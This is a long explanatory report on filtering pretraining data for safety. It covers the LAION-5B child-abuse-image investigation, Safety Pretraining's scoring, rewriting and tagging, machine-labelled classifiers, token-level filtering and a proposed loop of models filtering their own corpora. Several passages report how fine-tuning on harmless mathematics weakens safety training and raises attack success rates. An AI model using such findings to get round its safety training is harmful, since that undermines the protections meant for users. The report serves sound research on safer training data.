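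Then the team trained new language models from scratch on the filtered data. The prompted model had won the first comparison, but adding it produced the worst filter. The language model trained on that filter's output scored slightly *higher* on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. OpenAI's moderation classifier had likewise improved most from labelled user text. A few hundred expert labels on documents from the real corpus might have exposed the weakness before the team trained any language models.

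Using the fine-tuned model alone gave the best results. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the 8.7-point lead over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, science, prose and code did not drop significantly, and mathematics scores varied too much to interpret.

The team chose among its three filters using the same weapons questions it used to report the result, so the true effect may be a little smaller than a third. *Deep Ignorance* reported a reduction of about half on multiple-choice questions, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the models, subjects and filters were different. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed, and they list this as future work. Both teams deleted whole documents, though some newer filters work on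 individual tokens.

### How LAION-5B came to include child abuse images

In 2022, the non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions, taken from Common Crawl. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. LAION did not distribute the images themselves, so each developer had to download them.

LAION had tried to remove illegal images with an automatic classifier and a list of keywords. The classifier also scored how likely each remaining image was to be unsafe, which mainly meant sexual, and LAION published the scores so that developers could set their own thresholds.

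In December 2023, Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory research centre, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. According to 404 Media, he found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them.

*Child abuse images found in AI training data* (Axios, 2023) reports that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April. But nobody could easily investigate, because people may not legally search for such material and must report it if they come across it, as Thiel explained in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023).

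### Finding images without looking at them

Thiel's team worked mostly with hashes, short codes computed from image files. Child protection organizations keep lists of hashes for images their staff have confirmed as abuse. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical copy, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match a resized or slightly altered copy.

The PhotoDNA service accepted about five links a second by default, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. Random sampling would also have been too slow, because with one confirmed image per 5.8 million links, finding 50 would have meant checking about 290 million. The team therefore started with the images that LAION's classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe. It sent their links to PhotoDNA and passed any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view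 the images. The team then searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones, much as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2.

A classifier from the child safety organization Thorn picked out possible cases that were not on any list of known abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the most likely ones. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse images themselves.

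LAION's own classifier had given most of the images they found an "unsafe" score above 90%, but it couldn't distinguish illegal images from legal pornography, and LAION had left high-scoring images in the dataset. The early Stable Diffusion models were trained on a broad selection that included such high-scoring images. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had worked with a child protection organization.

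Thiel's count was a minimum, because about 30% of the links he checked were already dead, and some of the missing images may still have been online when developers downloaded them. He guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

### Cleaning the list without publishing a directory

LAION took the dataset down in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. To clean it, LAION compared the dataset with hash lists from the Canadian centre, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and Thiel (LAION, 2024). The first two lists had 16.2 million entries between them. LAION had computed hashes for its images in early 2023 to stop anyone from swapping in different images, so it could make the comparison without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links.

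LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands, but the figure covers only images that the partner organizations already knew about. LAION matched exact hashes, which would also miss altered copies of those images. The figure is an upper bound on how many of the matched links still worked, because LAION could not check them and thinks that many were dead.

Anyone with the old dataset could compare it with the new version and find the removed links. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links to suspected abuse images, this comparison would have listed those links. LAION instead removed about 65 million links, including all those with an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords, so only about one removed link in 29,000 leads to a suspected abuse image. A stricter version also drops images with unsafe scores above 0.45 and leaves out 176 million links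 in total.

Deleting so many harmless images here hides which ones are harmful, though it would be a serious fault in most filters. The same method could protect labels on dangerous biology if a developer removed enough harmless papers along with the sensitive ones.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on the old version. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's improvements but wanted developers to withdraw the models that could still produce abuse images. One older version of Stable Diffusion remained easily available until the week of the article.

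### Unsafe images from filtered data

Removing abuse images from the training data may not stop a model from producing them, because the model could combine what it has learned from legal images. A common proposal is to remove all pictures of children as well. Cretu and seven co-authors (2025) tested this with a harmless stand-in for abuse images. They found that current detectors can't find every picture of a child in a dataset, and that the filtering gave only limited protection.

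In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) examined more generally what filtering can achieve, without using illegal material. They counted an image as unsafe if a classifier called LlavaGuard flagged it in a category such as nudity, violence or self-harm. Their training set contained 7.94 million images generated by other AI models, of which LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 (1.2%). They trained the same image model on several versions of this set, removing the flagged images from one version and duplicating them in others. They then gave each trained model 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe images and 1,000 ordinary ones, and used LlavaGuard to judge the results.

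| Flagged images in training data | Unsafe output, provocative prompts | Unsafe output, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% (original) | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Removing the flagged images from the original collection reduced unsafe output from provocative prompts by about a fifth. Friedrich and colleagues also report a 35% reduction, but they measured it against a version in which they had duplicated flagged images to make them 5% of the collection. Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality.

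The share of flagged images mattered more than their number. The model produced unsafe images for 26.2% of all prompts when the same 96,000 made up 9.6% of a collection of 1 million, compared with 20.6% when they were spread among 7.94 million. This suggests that removing a given share of the unsafe images would help about as much in a larger dataset, although LAION-5B is more than 700 times the size of the largest collection the team tested.

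The model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe ones, possibly because LlavaGuard had missed some. At least two of three other classifiers flagged 1.0% of the images it had passed, or about 78,000, nearly as many as LlavaGuard had removed. The team therefore trained another model only on images that all four classifiers had passed. Its rate of unsafe output across all prompts was 13.6%, down from 16.6%. Training on real photographs that LlavaGuard had passed raised the rate to 23.1%.

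Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model probably builds unsafe images out of individually safe parts. The component that interprets prompts, which was trained separately, also contributes. When the team replaced it with a version designed to be safer, the rate dropped to 9.6%. The classifiers may have misjudged some of the remaining images, since the four classifiers' estimates for the filtered model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. Human labels on a sample of the generated images would help show how many were really unsafe.

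The effect also varied by type of harm. Models produced steadily more nudity and sexual content as the share of flagged images in their training data rose, but hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship. This fits the explanation in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model needs examples to learn what something looks like, but an image can be hateful because of how it combines ordinary things. The benefits of filtering were less durable than in the biology experiment. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered model on attractive images that all four classifiers had labeled safe, its rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

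### Work that volunteers could still do

Volunteers can't decide which biology papers are dangerous, but they could help find what a blocklist misses. Suppose they read 10,000 randomly chosen documents that the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist had passed and marked any that discussed microbes, viruses or toxins. Most people can recognize those topics, and the labels wouldn't reveal which documents are dangerous. If volunteers marked 2%, experts would need to read only 200 documents.

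If the experts found no proxy knowledge in any of them, the rule of three would put the number of missed documents below about 113,000 out of the 375 million passed. Since the blocklist caught an estimated 3.9 million, its recall on real web pages would be at least 97%. This result would depend on volunteers marking every relevant page, which the project could test by mixing in known examples of harmless microbiology. With three volunteers per document, the work would take 30,000 labels.

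Volunteers could also check some of the roughly 30 million harmless documents that the blocklist probably removed. They should read only those that the classifier, with its very cautious threshold, would have restored, because about one in nine documents in a random sample of all the deletions would be the sensitive kind. They would sort these by subject, such as patient advice, farming, school lessons or news about an epidemic. A sample of 400 would measure each subject's share to within about 5 percentage points, and developers could then restore the subjects that had lost the most.

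For images, even checking for wrongly removed items can be unsafe. A random sample of 10,000 of the 65 million links that LAION removed would have a 29% chance of including at least one of the 2,236 suspected abuse links, compared with about 0.4% for a sample of the same size from the original dataset. A project should check every image against the hash lists before showing it to anyone. Because the lists don't cover new material, it should also keep volunteers away from high-scoring images. Volunteers could review low-scoring images for mistakes such as mislabelled medical diagrams or works of art.

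No check can guarantee that volunteers won't come across a child abuse image, so they would need a way to report a suspected one to an authorised body without copying or sharing it. Before the LAION-5B investigation, an outside party had told Thiel's team that it suspected a problem but couldn't get anyone to act.

Outsiders can also find harms that no hash list covers. During the clean-up, Human Rights Watch sent 399 links to LAION. The linked pictures were not illegal but might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed the problem for only some of them and removed every link that matched.

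## Safety Pretraining and other filters trained on a language model's labels

Both biology filters above relied on language models for many of their labels, partly because few people are qualified to judge the material. Developers now often use language models to label hate speech, violence and self-harm too, although ordinary people can judge these. They usually follow the process described in the first section, with a large language model in place of the annotators.

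### Cost, speed and consistency

Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 3 million web pages. A person judging one page a minute would need 25 working years to label them all. One human label per page would cost $1.35 million at 45 cents a label, the lowest estimate of what OpenAI paid Sama.

Developers can also run an open model on their own hardware. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used one to generate a short comment on each of 51.4 million documents, which took about 13,000 processor-hours. At a rental price of $3 per processor-hour, that would cost about $39,000, or less than a tenth of a cent per document.

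The best models still take too much computing time to run on every document. Minder and colleagues estimated that a job of 102 million documents would take 1.7 million processor-hours with Kimi K2.5, compared with 10,800 for the model that needed the least, so they used Kimi K2.5 only to check samples of other models' work. Developers train small classifiers on a large model's labels for the same reason.

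A model doesn't get tired or distressed, and it reads every page under the same instructions. The two Czech annotators in the first section, by contrast, understood the same question differently. But machine labels are consistent only while the model stays the same. Mendu and colleagues gave the prompt they had written for GPT-4o to other models and compared the answers with their experts' labels on 491 pages:

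| Model given the prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 79% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 76% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 50% | 3% |

They had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, so they had expected the other models to do badly. When a company retires a model, a project that depends on it may therefore have to rewrite its prompt and recheck the labels.

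Even the same model's labels can vary from run to run. Minder and colleagues revised Kimi K2.5's instructions about 50 times, until the model's decisions to accept or reject a comment matched those of human reviewers about 80% of the time. Agreement adjusted for chance was 0.55, and repeating the test with identical instructions could shift that figure by about 0.13. These decisions were about how well a comment was written, so they are weak evidence of how well the model recognizes harm.

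Consistent mistakes are a bigger problem than random ones. Asking a model three times and taking the majority answer would remove random mistakes, but not those it makes every time.

### How Safety Pretraining scored web pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model safer during pretraining, because users can easily undo safety training that comes later. They had GPT-4o-mini score pages from FineWeb from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and briefly explain each score. They then trained a classifier on the scores and used it on 600 billion tokens.

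Safety Pretraining is unclear about the labels used to train its filter. The abstract describes 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, but a later passage calls 10,000 examples "expert-annotated". An appendix lists a mixture of 39,000 examples, including 9,000 from the forum 4chan and two collections of toxic text.

The scoring scale is broad. A page scores 1 for mild profanity, 2 for a brief mention of political or religious beliefs, 3 for stereotypes or a passing mention of self-harm, 4 for slurs or conspiracy theories, and 5 for threats or hate speech. A suicide-prevention page could therefore score 3 for its subject alone, although Mendu and colleagues would call it topical and keep it. Broad labels also don't replace the experts described in the previous section. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), which uses a similarly general idea of harm, acknowledges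 that its method probably needs extra work for biological weapons and cybersecurity.

Safety Pretraining scored each page with two programs and kept the higher score, to miss fewer unsafe pages. One was a small classifier trained on the labels, and the other was Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model given the same written instructions as GPT-4o-mini.

Maini and colleagues tested these programs on 3,001 held-out pages. GPT-4o-mini had scored 151 of them at 3 or higher. The figures in the table are calculated from the published counts, with those 151 pages taken as the harmful ones.

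| Classifier | Recall | Precision | Share of its 5s that GPT-4o-mini also scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (gte-base) | 68% | 52% | 39% |
| Larger classifier (gte-large) | 56% | 75% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 52% | 59% | 68% |
| gte-base and Qwen 2.5-7B combined | 87% | 37% | 26% |

Combining the scores from gte-base and Qwen raised recall but greatly lowered precision. The published counts don't quite fit the rule of keeping the higher score. The combination gave a 5 to 23 pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 0, but gte-base alone gave a 5 to only 11 such pages and Qwen to none. The team may have used a different version of gte-base or Qwen in the combination.

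The table measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini, and Maini and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with it. They do mention human scores when explaining why they rejected Llama models as labellers. Llama often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers scored 0. One version gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorized sunglasses, citing "potential radiation exposure". A small version of Qwen gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for "illegal activity". People can spot such mistakes at a glance, so collecting a few hundred human labels to check GPT-4o-mini too would have cost little.

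### Removing, rewriting and tagging

The team first trained a model only on pages that scored 0. It then tried to keep the information in the other pages but present it to the model differently.

Llama 3.1 rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as material for schoolchildren, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation, and explained why the subject was sensitive. The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and also had Llama rewrite these dialogues as articles with a moral lesson.

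Maini and colleagues intended the rewriting to preserve facts, but their example shows how it can lose them. The original page is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a parent explains the picture to a child. The published excerpt leaves out the place, the date and the fact that the victims were Black, and it adds trees that the caption doesn't mention.

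Tagging leaves the original text in place and inserts a special marker at random points in unsafe passages. The model learns to predict the marker near harmful text. When it later writes an answer, a program compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Korbak and others tried a related method in 2023, training models of about 100 million parameters on text marked with scores for human preferences. According to Maini and colleagues, those models were less toxic than models that learned the preferences only in fine-tuning.

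To measure the effect of each change, the team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all ordinary safety training, after which every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to weaken safety training, and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average ability score |
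|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | not reported |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Tags added | 8.4% | not reported |

Safety Pretraining cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4% by combining several methods. Removing the unsafe pages alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

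This is weak evidence against filters that remove only clearly harmful pages. The team kept only pages that scored 0, which excluded even mild profanity. The combined classifier scored 37% of the held-out pages above 0, but GPT-4o-mini had given most of those pages a 0. The five-point increase is also small enough that another training run might have given a different result.

Much of the later improvement probably came from the added text, since the refusals and moral lessons gave the model extra training in the behavior being tested. Tags helped more when the team included them in the pretraining data. About 8% of harmful requests then succeeded, compared with about 30% when the team used tags only in fine-tuning.

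The ability scores hardly changed, but the tests may have been too hard to reveal a loss. On two of the nine tests, all the models scored close to chance. The first model solved 7.0% of the school mathematics problems, and the one trained with moral lessons solved 4.7%. The published ability scores don't include the tagged model.

The three uses of the scores also differ in how much damage a wrong label does. When a harmless page is labeled harmful, filtering loses the page, while rewriting wastes some computing and may make the page's facts less precise. Tagging leaves the text intact but makes the tag a less reliable sign of harm.

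### HarmFormer and its human-labelled test set

Mendu and colleagues did check their machine labels against those of two experts, on 491 pages. The experts' adjusted agreement with each other was 0.77, and GPT-4o's labels had an F1 score of 0.83 against theirs. That score probably overstates how well GPT-4o labels ordinary pages, because the team revised the prompt to do well on those 491. GPT-4o had also selected the candidates from which most of the pages came, so the experts can have seen few of the harmful pages that it misses.

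The team then used GPT-4o's labels on about 250,000 pages to train HarmFormer, a much smaller classifier that rates pages as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. The team measured HarmFormer against GPT-4o's labels, so its F1 score of 0.85 isn't comparable with GPT-4o's own score, which was slightly lower.

The self-harm category shows how misleading it can be to measure HarmFormer against GPT-4o's labels. Of the pages HarmFormer labeled toxic in this category, GPT-4o had also labeled 88% toxic. But on the pages the experts reviewed, they agreed with only 59% of GPT-4o's toxic labels for self-harm. If both rates held on the same pages, only about half of HarmFormer's toxic labels would be correct. The 59% is uncertain because the experts found only 12 toxic pages about self-harm.

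HarmFormer also inherited GPT-4o's mistakes. Most of the pages it wrongly flagged were reports of hateful or violent incidents, a type of page that GPT-4o had also mislabeled. Training on more of GPT-4o's labels would repeat the mistake, but a few hundred human labels on news reports might correct it.

OpenAI's public moderation test set allows a fairer comparison. It has 1,680 texts labelled under OpenAI's rules. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.80, and the smaller HarmFormer's was 0.73. Both did better than Perspective, which scored 0.66. But most of the texts are much shorter than web pages, and 31% are toxic, so these scores don't measure how HarmFormer would perform on a whole corpus.

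### The Synthetic Persona audit

Minder and colleagues applied a classifier trained on machine labels to a new corpus. They wanted a model to learn an assistant's values from the start of pretraining, so they inserted short first-person comments, guided by a set of written principles, into harmful documents.

They found those documents with the classifier from *Safety Pretraining*, which they call the SafeLM classifier after that project's models. They treated every document that scored 3 or more as harmful, and these documents made up 5.5% of the text in their 500-billion-token corpus.

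A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then rescored samples of the flagged documents. It gave a 5 to about 26 (2.7%) of the 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5, and a 0 or 1 to 61% of them. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, lists of search keywords, chemical safety data sheets, and source code.

For documents that the classifier scored 5, precision could be anywhere from 2.7% to 39%, because documents that Opus scored 3 or 4 also count as harmful under the team's rule. Opus gave a lower score to 85% of the documents that the classifier scored 3, so at most 15% of those were harmful under the same rule.

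Agreement had been much higher in the original tests, where GPT-4o-mini agreed with 26% to 68% of the classifier's 5s, depending on the version. One likely reason for the drop is that the new corpus contained types of document, such as source code, that were rare in the classifier's training data. Opus may also have applied the scale more strictly than GPT-4o-mini.

The auditor was also a language model, so the audit measures how far two models disagree. Opus may have missed harm in some of the documents it scored 0 or 1. It was very likely right about most of the source code and safety data sheets, but only human labels could show how many of the 975 documents were severe.

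The audit also doesn't measure recall. Both samples came from documents that scored 3 or more, so nobody looked for severe documents among the roughly 450 million that the team left unannotated. Even if someone read 3,000 of these at random and found no severe ones, up to about 0.1% of them, or 450,000 documents, could still be severe.

The false alarms did limited damage in this project. A mistaken comment on a chemical safety sheet, for example, wastes a few dozen tokens. The team also deliberately added comments to an equal amount of randomly chosen harmless text, so that the model would not associate its values only with harmful material.

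The errors matter more for a comparison model that Minder and colleagues trained without the flagged documents. Models trained on the comments resisted attempts to get around their safety training better than this one did. But if most of the flagged documents were harmless, the filter was poor, and a model trained with a more accurate filter might have resisted better.

### Filtering words instead of documents

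A document-level filter removes or keeps a whole page, even if only one paragraph is harmful. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested removing only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to stop models from learning it while letting them learn biology.

Nobody had labelled millions of individual tokens as medical, and doing it by hand would be very slow. They produced the labels automatically:

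1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular pattern in text.
2. One model described each feature in words, and another decided which descriptions were medical. After discarding unreliable descriptions, the team had about 600 medical features.
3. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly.
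4. They extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated any medical feature, until no more qualified. In a phrase such as "insert the catheter", this can add the first two words to the third.

The team used these labels to train a small classifier, which took much less compute to run on a whole corpus. It had an F1 score of 0.89 against the automatic labels on web pages.

Filtering tokens removed as much medical ability as filtering documents, with less damage to the models' ability in biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, an unfiltered model needed about one 7,000th of the computing power to predict medical text as well as a model trained with the medical tokens removed. It needed about one 30th to match a model trained with document filtering. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

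Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary ones. This seems to contradict *Safety Pretraining*, in which filtering made refusals less reliable. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily recognize a subject missing from its training data, but that insults and threats are harder to recognize because they use ordinary words that also appear often in harmless text.

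### Learning from weak labels

Detailed token labels may not be necessary. In one experiment, Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or sentences, then gave every token the label of its source text, so even "the" counted as medical in a medical article. Classifiers trained on these crude labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens. This is likely because "the" also appears in many non-medical texts, so its labels largely cancel out, while "catheter" appears mostly in medical ones.

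In another experiment, a weak classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model labelled new data, and a stronger classifier built on a 224-million-parameter model was trained on those labels. The stronger classifier became more accurate than the weak one when the labels were for individual tokens, but it always did worse when they were for whole documents.

Rathi and Radford don't explain the difference. The number of labels may be one cause, because half of their training data contained about 4 million token labels but only 64,000 document labels.

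The number matters because a classifier trained on enough examples can average out random errors. Suppose a weak classifier correctly labels "catheter" as medical 80% of the time and errs at random. A stronger classifier trained on 1,000 of those labels will learn that the word is usually medical, and may then label it correctly every time. But if the weak classifier always mistakes a computer virus for a disease, the stronger one will probably learn the same mistake, and more labels of the same kind would not help. HarmFormer kept flagging news reports for the same reason.

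Volunteers could take advantage of this by labelling sentences or whole pages, which is much easier than marking individual words. A classifier could then be trained on those labels to identify which words matter. This approach would probably work best for subjects with their own vocabulary. A news report that quotes a threat contains the same words as the threat, so a token-level filter might not distinguish them reliably.

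### Lowering the threshold to compensate

Averaging helps only while a classifier is learning. Random errors in the filter's final decisions let through some text on every subject. When Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of those decisions, filtering quickly became less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the automatic labels on 11% of tokens, and reversing one decision in ten raises the disagreement to about 19%.

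One proposal is to compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold. The filter then removes nearly all of the unwanted text along with a good deal of harmless text, but a large enough model may still learn what it needs from the rest.

The first section's example, in which 5 million of a billion documents are harmful, gives an idea of how much poor labels matter. Suppose training on poor labels produces a weaker classifier than the good one in that example, and its scores for harmful and safe documents form two bell curves only two standard deviations apart.

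| Classifier | Harmful documents caught | Harmful documents left | Safe documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 0.5 million | 10 million |
| Weak, same false-positive rate | 37% | 3.1 million | 10 million |
| Weak, lower threshold | 90% | 0.5 million | 235 million |

The lower threshold restores recall but discards almost a quarter of the safe documents. A developer with plenty of data might accept that loss, but one working in a language with little text probably could not.

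Rathi and Radford tested the idea by training models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered at different thresholds. As models grew, stricter filtering gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, although it also made the models worse at everything else. But they used their best classifier throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that a poor one would work as well.

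Lowering the threshold also doesn't help with harmful documents that a classifier confidently scores as safe. If GPT-4o-mini had labeled every example of a new kind of scam as safe, a classifier trained on its labels might give such pages harm scores no higher than a recipe's, and a threshold low enough to remove the scams would also remove recipes.

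## Letting a model filter its own training corpus

A different classifier might catch some harmful documents that a lower threshold can't. In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Young proposes a way to keep producing new classifiers. A developer trains a language model on a filtered corpus, has that model filter the corpus again, trains another model on what is left, and repeats. Young offers theory but no experiments, and calls on researchers who can pretrain models to test the idea.

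### How the loop works

Call the starting corpus C₀. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a model from scratch on the current corpus, Cₙ.
2. Have the model judge every document in Cₙ.
3. Delete the documents it judges harmful. The rest form the next corpus, Cₙ₊₁.

The loop ends when a model deletes nothing from its own training corpus, so that Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ. Mathematicians call such a corpus a fixed point, and Young calls it self-consistent.

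The case for the loop starts from evidence that filtering works, such as *Deep Ignorance*. If cleaner data produces a safer model, that model may also judge documents better than its predecessor.

Young also presents the loop as a form of scalable oversight, a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check in full. People could supervise a model partly by sampling its corpus, since most people can read a web page but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of parameters. Even one round also produces the model's verdict on every document, and researchers could use these verdicts to study what the model treats as harmful. A labelling project could also use them to choose documents for volunteers, by picking those on which two successive models disagree.

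A document's effect on a model isn't always visible in its text, even though documents are easier to read than parameters. Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves an ability without containing the relevant knowledge, so a classifier that looks for that knowledge could leave the text in the corpus. Developers would still have to test the model itself.

The loop also needs a definition of harm. A newly pretrained model only continues text, so the developer has to give it instructions or train it on labelled examples before it can judge whether text is harmful. If every round uses the same instructions or labels, a gap in them affects every round.

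### What the convergence proof covers

Young shows that the loop always reaches a fixed point. Each round either deletes at least one document or ends the loop, so a corpus of N documents allows at most N rounds of deletion.

This argument holds whether or not the deletions are correct. A filter that deletes every page containing the word "Tuesday" reaches a fixed point after one round. A filter that flags nothing reaches one immediately, with all the harmful documents still in place, and a filter that flags everything ends with an empty corpus. A model trained on propaganda might also fail to flag it. If a model finds nothing to remove from its own training corpus, that is therefore only weak evidence that the corpus is clean.

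The proof also requires every deletion to be permanent, including mistaken ones. If later models could restore documents, the loop might never converge, because one model could keep restoring what another had deleted.

### Documents the model never recognizes

Young's second result describes how quickly repeated filtering removes harmful documents. If each round removes a share p of those that remain, a share (1 − p)ⁿ of the original number is left after n rounds. With p at 80%, three rounds leave 0.2³, or 0.8%.

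Constant filter quality is quite a strong assumption, although Young calls it weak. It requires the documents that survive one round to be as easy to catch in the next, even though a similar model has already missed them.

Suppose a corpus of 1 million documents includes 10,000 harmful ones. In every round of filtering, the model misses the same 2,000 of these, perhaps because they are a new kind of scam, and catches 80% of the others.

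| Round | Harmful documents left, by the formula | Harmful documents left, with the blind spot | Share of remaining harm caught in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,600 | 64% |
| 2 | 400 | 2,320 | 36% |
| 3 | 80 | 2,064 | 11% |

After three rounds, 2,064 harmful documents remain instead of 80, and further rounds would never bring the total below 2,000. Measuring p in the first round wouldn't reveal the problem, because a developer who found that the round had caught 64% would expect about 470 documents to remain after the third.

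The model would pass nearly all the remaining documents, so the corpus would look clean if judged by the model alone. People could discover the remaining harmful documents by reading a random sample of 3,000 documents, provided they recognized the scam. This would take about 50 hours. The sample would contain about six of the harmful documents on average, with only a 0.2% chance of containing none.

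The same arithmetic applies to harmless documents. If a model wrongly deletes 1% of them in each round and makes different mistakes each time, ten rounds delete almost 10%. If it makes the same mistakes each time, the loss stops at 1%, but it probably also misses the same harmful documents in every round. Repetition therefore helps most when models make different mistakes. In that case, a developer could instead train several classifiers on different labelled examples and run them all over the corpus once, which would take much less compute than pretraining a new model for every round.

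### Useful documents that are also harmful

Young also derives a bound on how much capability filtering can remove. Suppose a corpus has 100 harmful documents and 1,000 useful ones, and 10 documents are both, such as detailed histories of chemical attacks. If the filter removes only those 10, the corpus loses 1% of its useful documents, which is more than the 0.1% loss the bound allows.

Filters don't remove harmful documents at random. A detailed history may be among the first removed because it contains many of the technical terms that classifiers use to identify harmful text. If removal were random, the lower figure would be right on average, since removing 10 of the 100 harmful documents would take about one of the 10 useful ones, or 0.1% of the 1,000.

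The example also treats every useful document as equally valuable. Removing 1% of a corpus might have no measurable effect on a model, or it might eliminate most of the corpus's material on one subject.

### Repeated filtering of images and captions

The closest experiment to Young's loop is about data quality rather than safety. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 11.5 million image-caption pairs from the web, many with captions that had little to do with the images. The researchers trained CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text, and used it to select the 30% of pairs that matched best. They trained a second model from scratch on that selection, used it to make a new selection, and so on.

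| Training data | Average score on 38 tasks |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 13.5 |
| Pairs selected by the first model | 14.6 |
| Pairs selected by the second model | 15.4 |
| Pairs selected by the third model | 15.6 |
| Pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP model | 15.8 |
| All pairs, in one run four times as long | 18.4 |

This supports part of Young's argument, because better data produced a better filter, which then selected better data. But the gains shrank quickly, and the last one is within the variation between training runs. One long run without filtering did better than four short ones. That comparison matters less for safety, since training longer on unfiltered text would not make a language model safer.

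Unlike in Young's loop, each round rescored the whole dataset, so a pair rejected by one model could return in the next selection. In their main method, Nicolicioiu and colleagues kept training one model on the whole dataset and gave the selected pairs twice the weight. They reasoned that a model early in training can't distinguish a difficult but useful example from a bad one. In longer runs, training only on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had selected gave an average score of 17.3, compared with 19.0 for training on all pairs. A safety filter can't copy this method directly, because the model would still learn from harmful documents left in the mixture.

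CLIP also has an advantage over a language model because it is trained to match images with captions, which is what the filter measures. A better CLIP model is therefore a better filter. A language model is trained to predict text, and getting better at that doesn't necessarily make it better at judging harm. Removing harmful text from its training data could even make it worse at this.

### Whether clean training weakens recognition

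Longpre and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text filtered with Perspective at different thresholds, then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested how well it identified toxic text.

The strictest filter removed 39% of the documents and reduced the models' scores by 5.2% in relative terms. Most of the drop came from the adversarial Dynabench entries, where the score on the fourth round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Scores on the two other datasets fell by less than 2 points. The mildest filter, which removed about 2% of the documents, reduced the scores by 0.7%. A reverse filter, which removed the 8% of documents with the *lowest* toxicity scores, improved identification by 1.4%.

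Some of the loss under the strictest filter may have come from having less text of every kind. But fine-tuning gave every model human-labelled examples of toxicity, which probably hid part of the difference. A model that judged documents from instructions alone might lose more.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided the first problem by keeping the amount of clean text constant. They added text from 4chan, a forum with many abusive posts, in steps up to 25% of the training data. Their 1-billion-parameter models got better at detecting toxic statements as they added more of it.

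They also trained simple classifiers on the activity of individual components inside two of the models. The classifiers for the model trained with the most 4chan text were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate on average. The difference is small, but the comparison model was also trained on some toxic text, because its data came from C4, which still contains some toxic pages.

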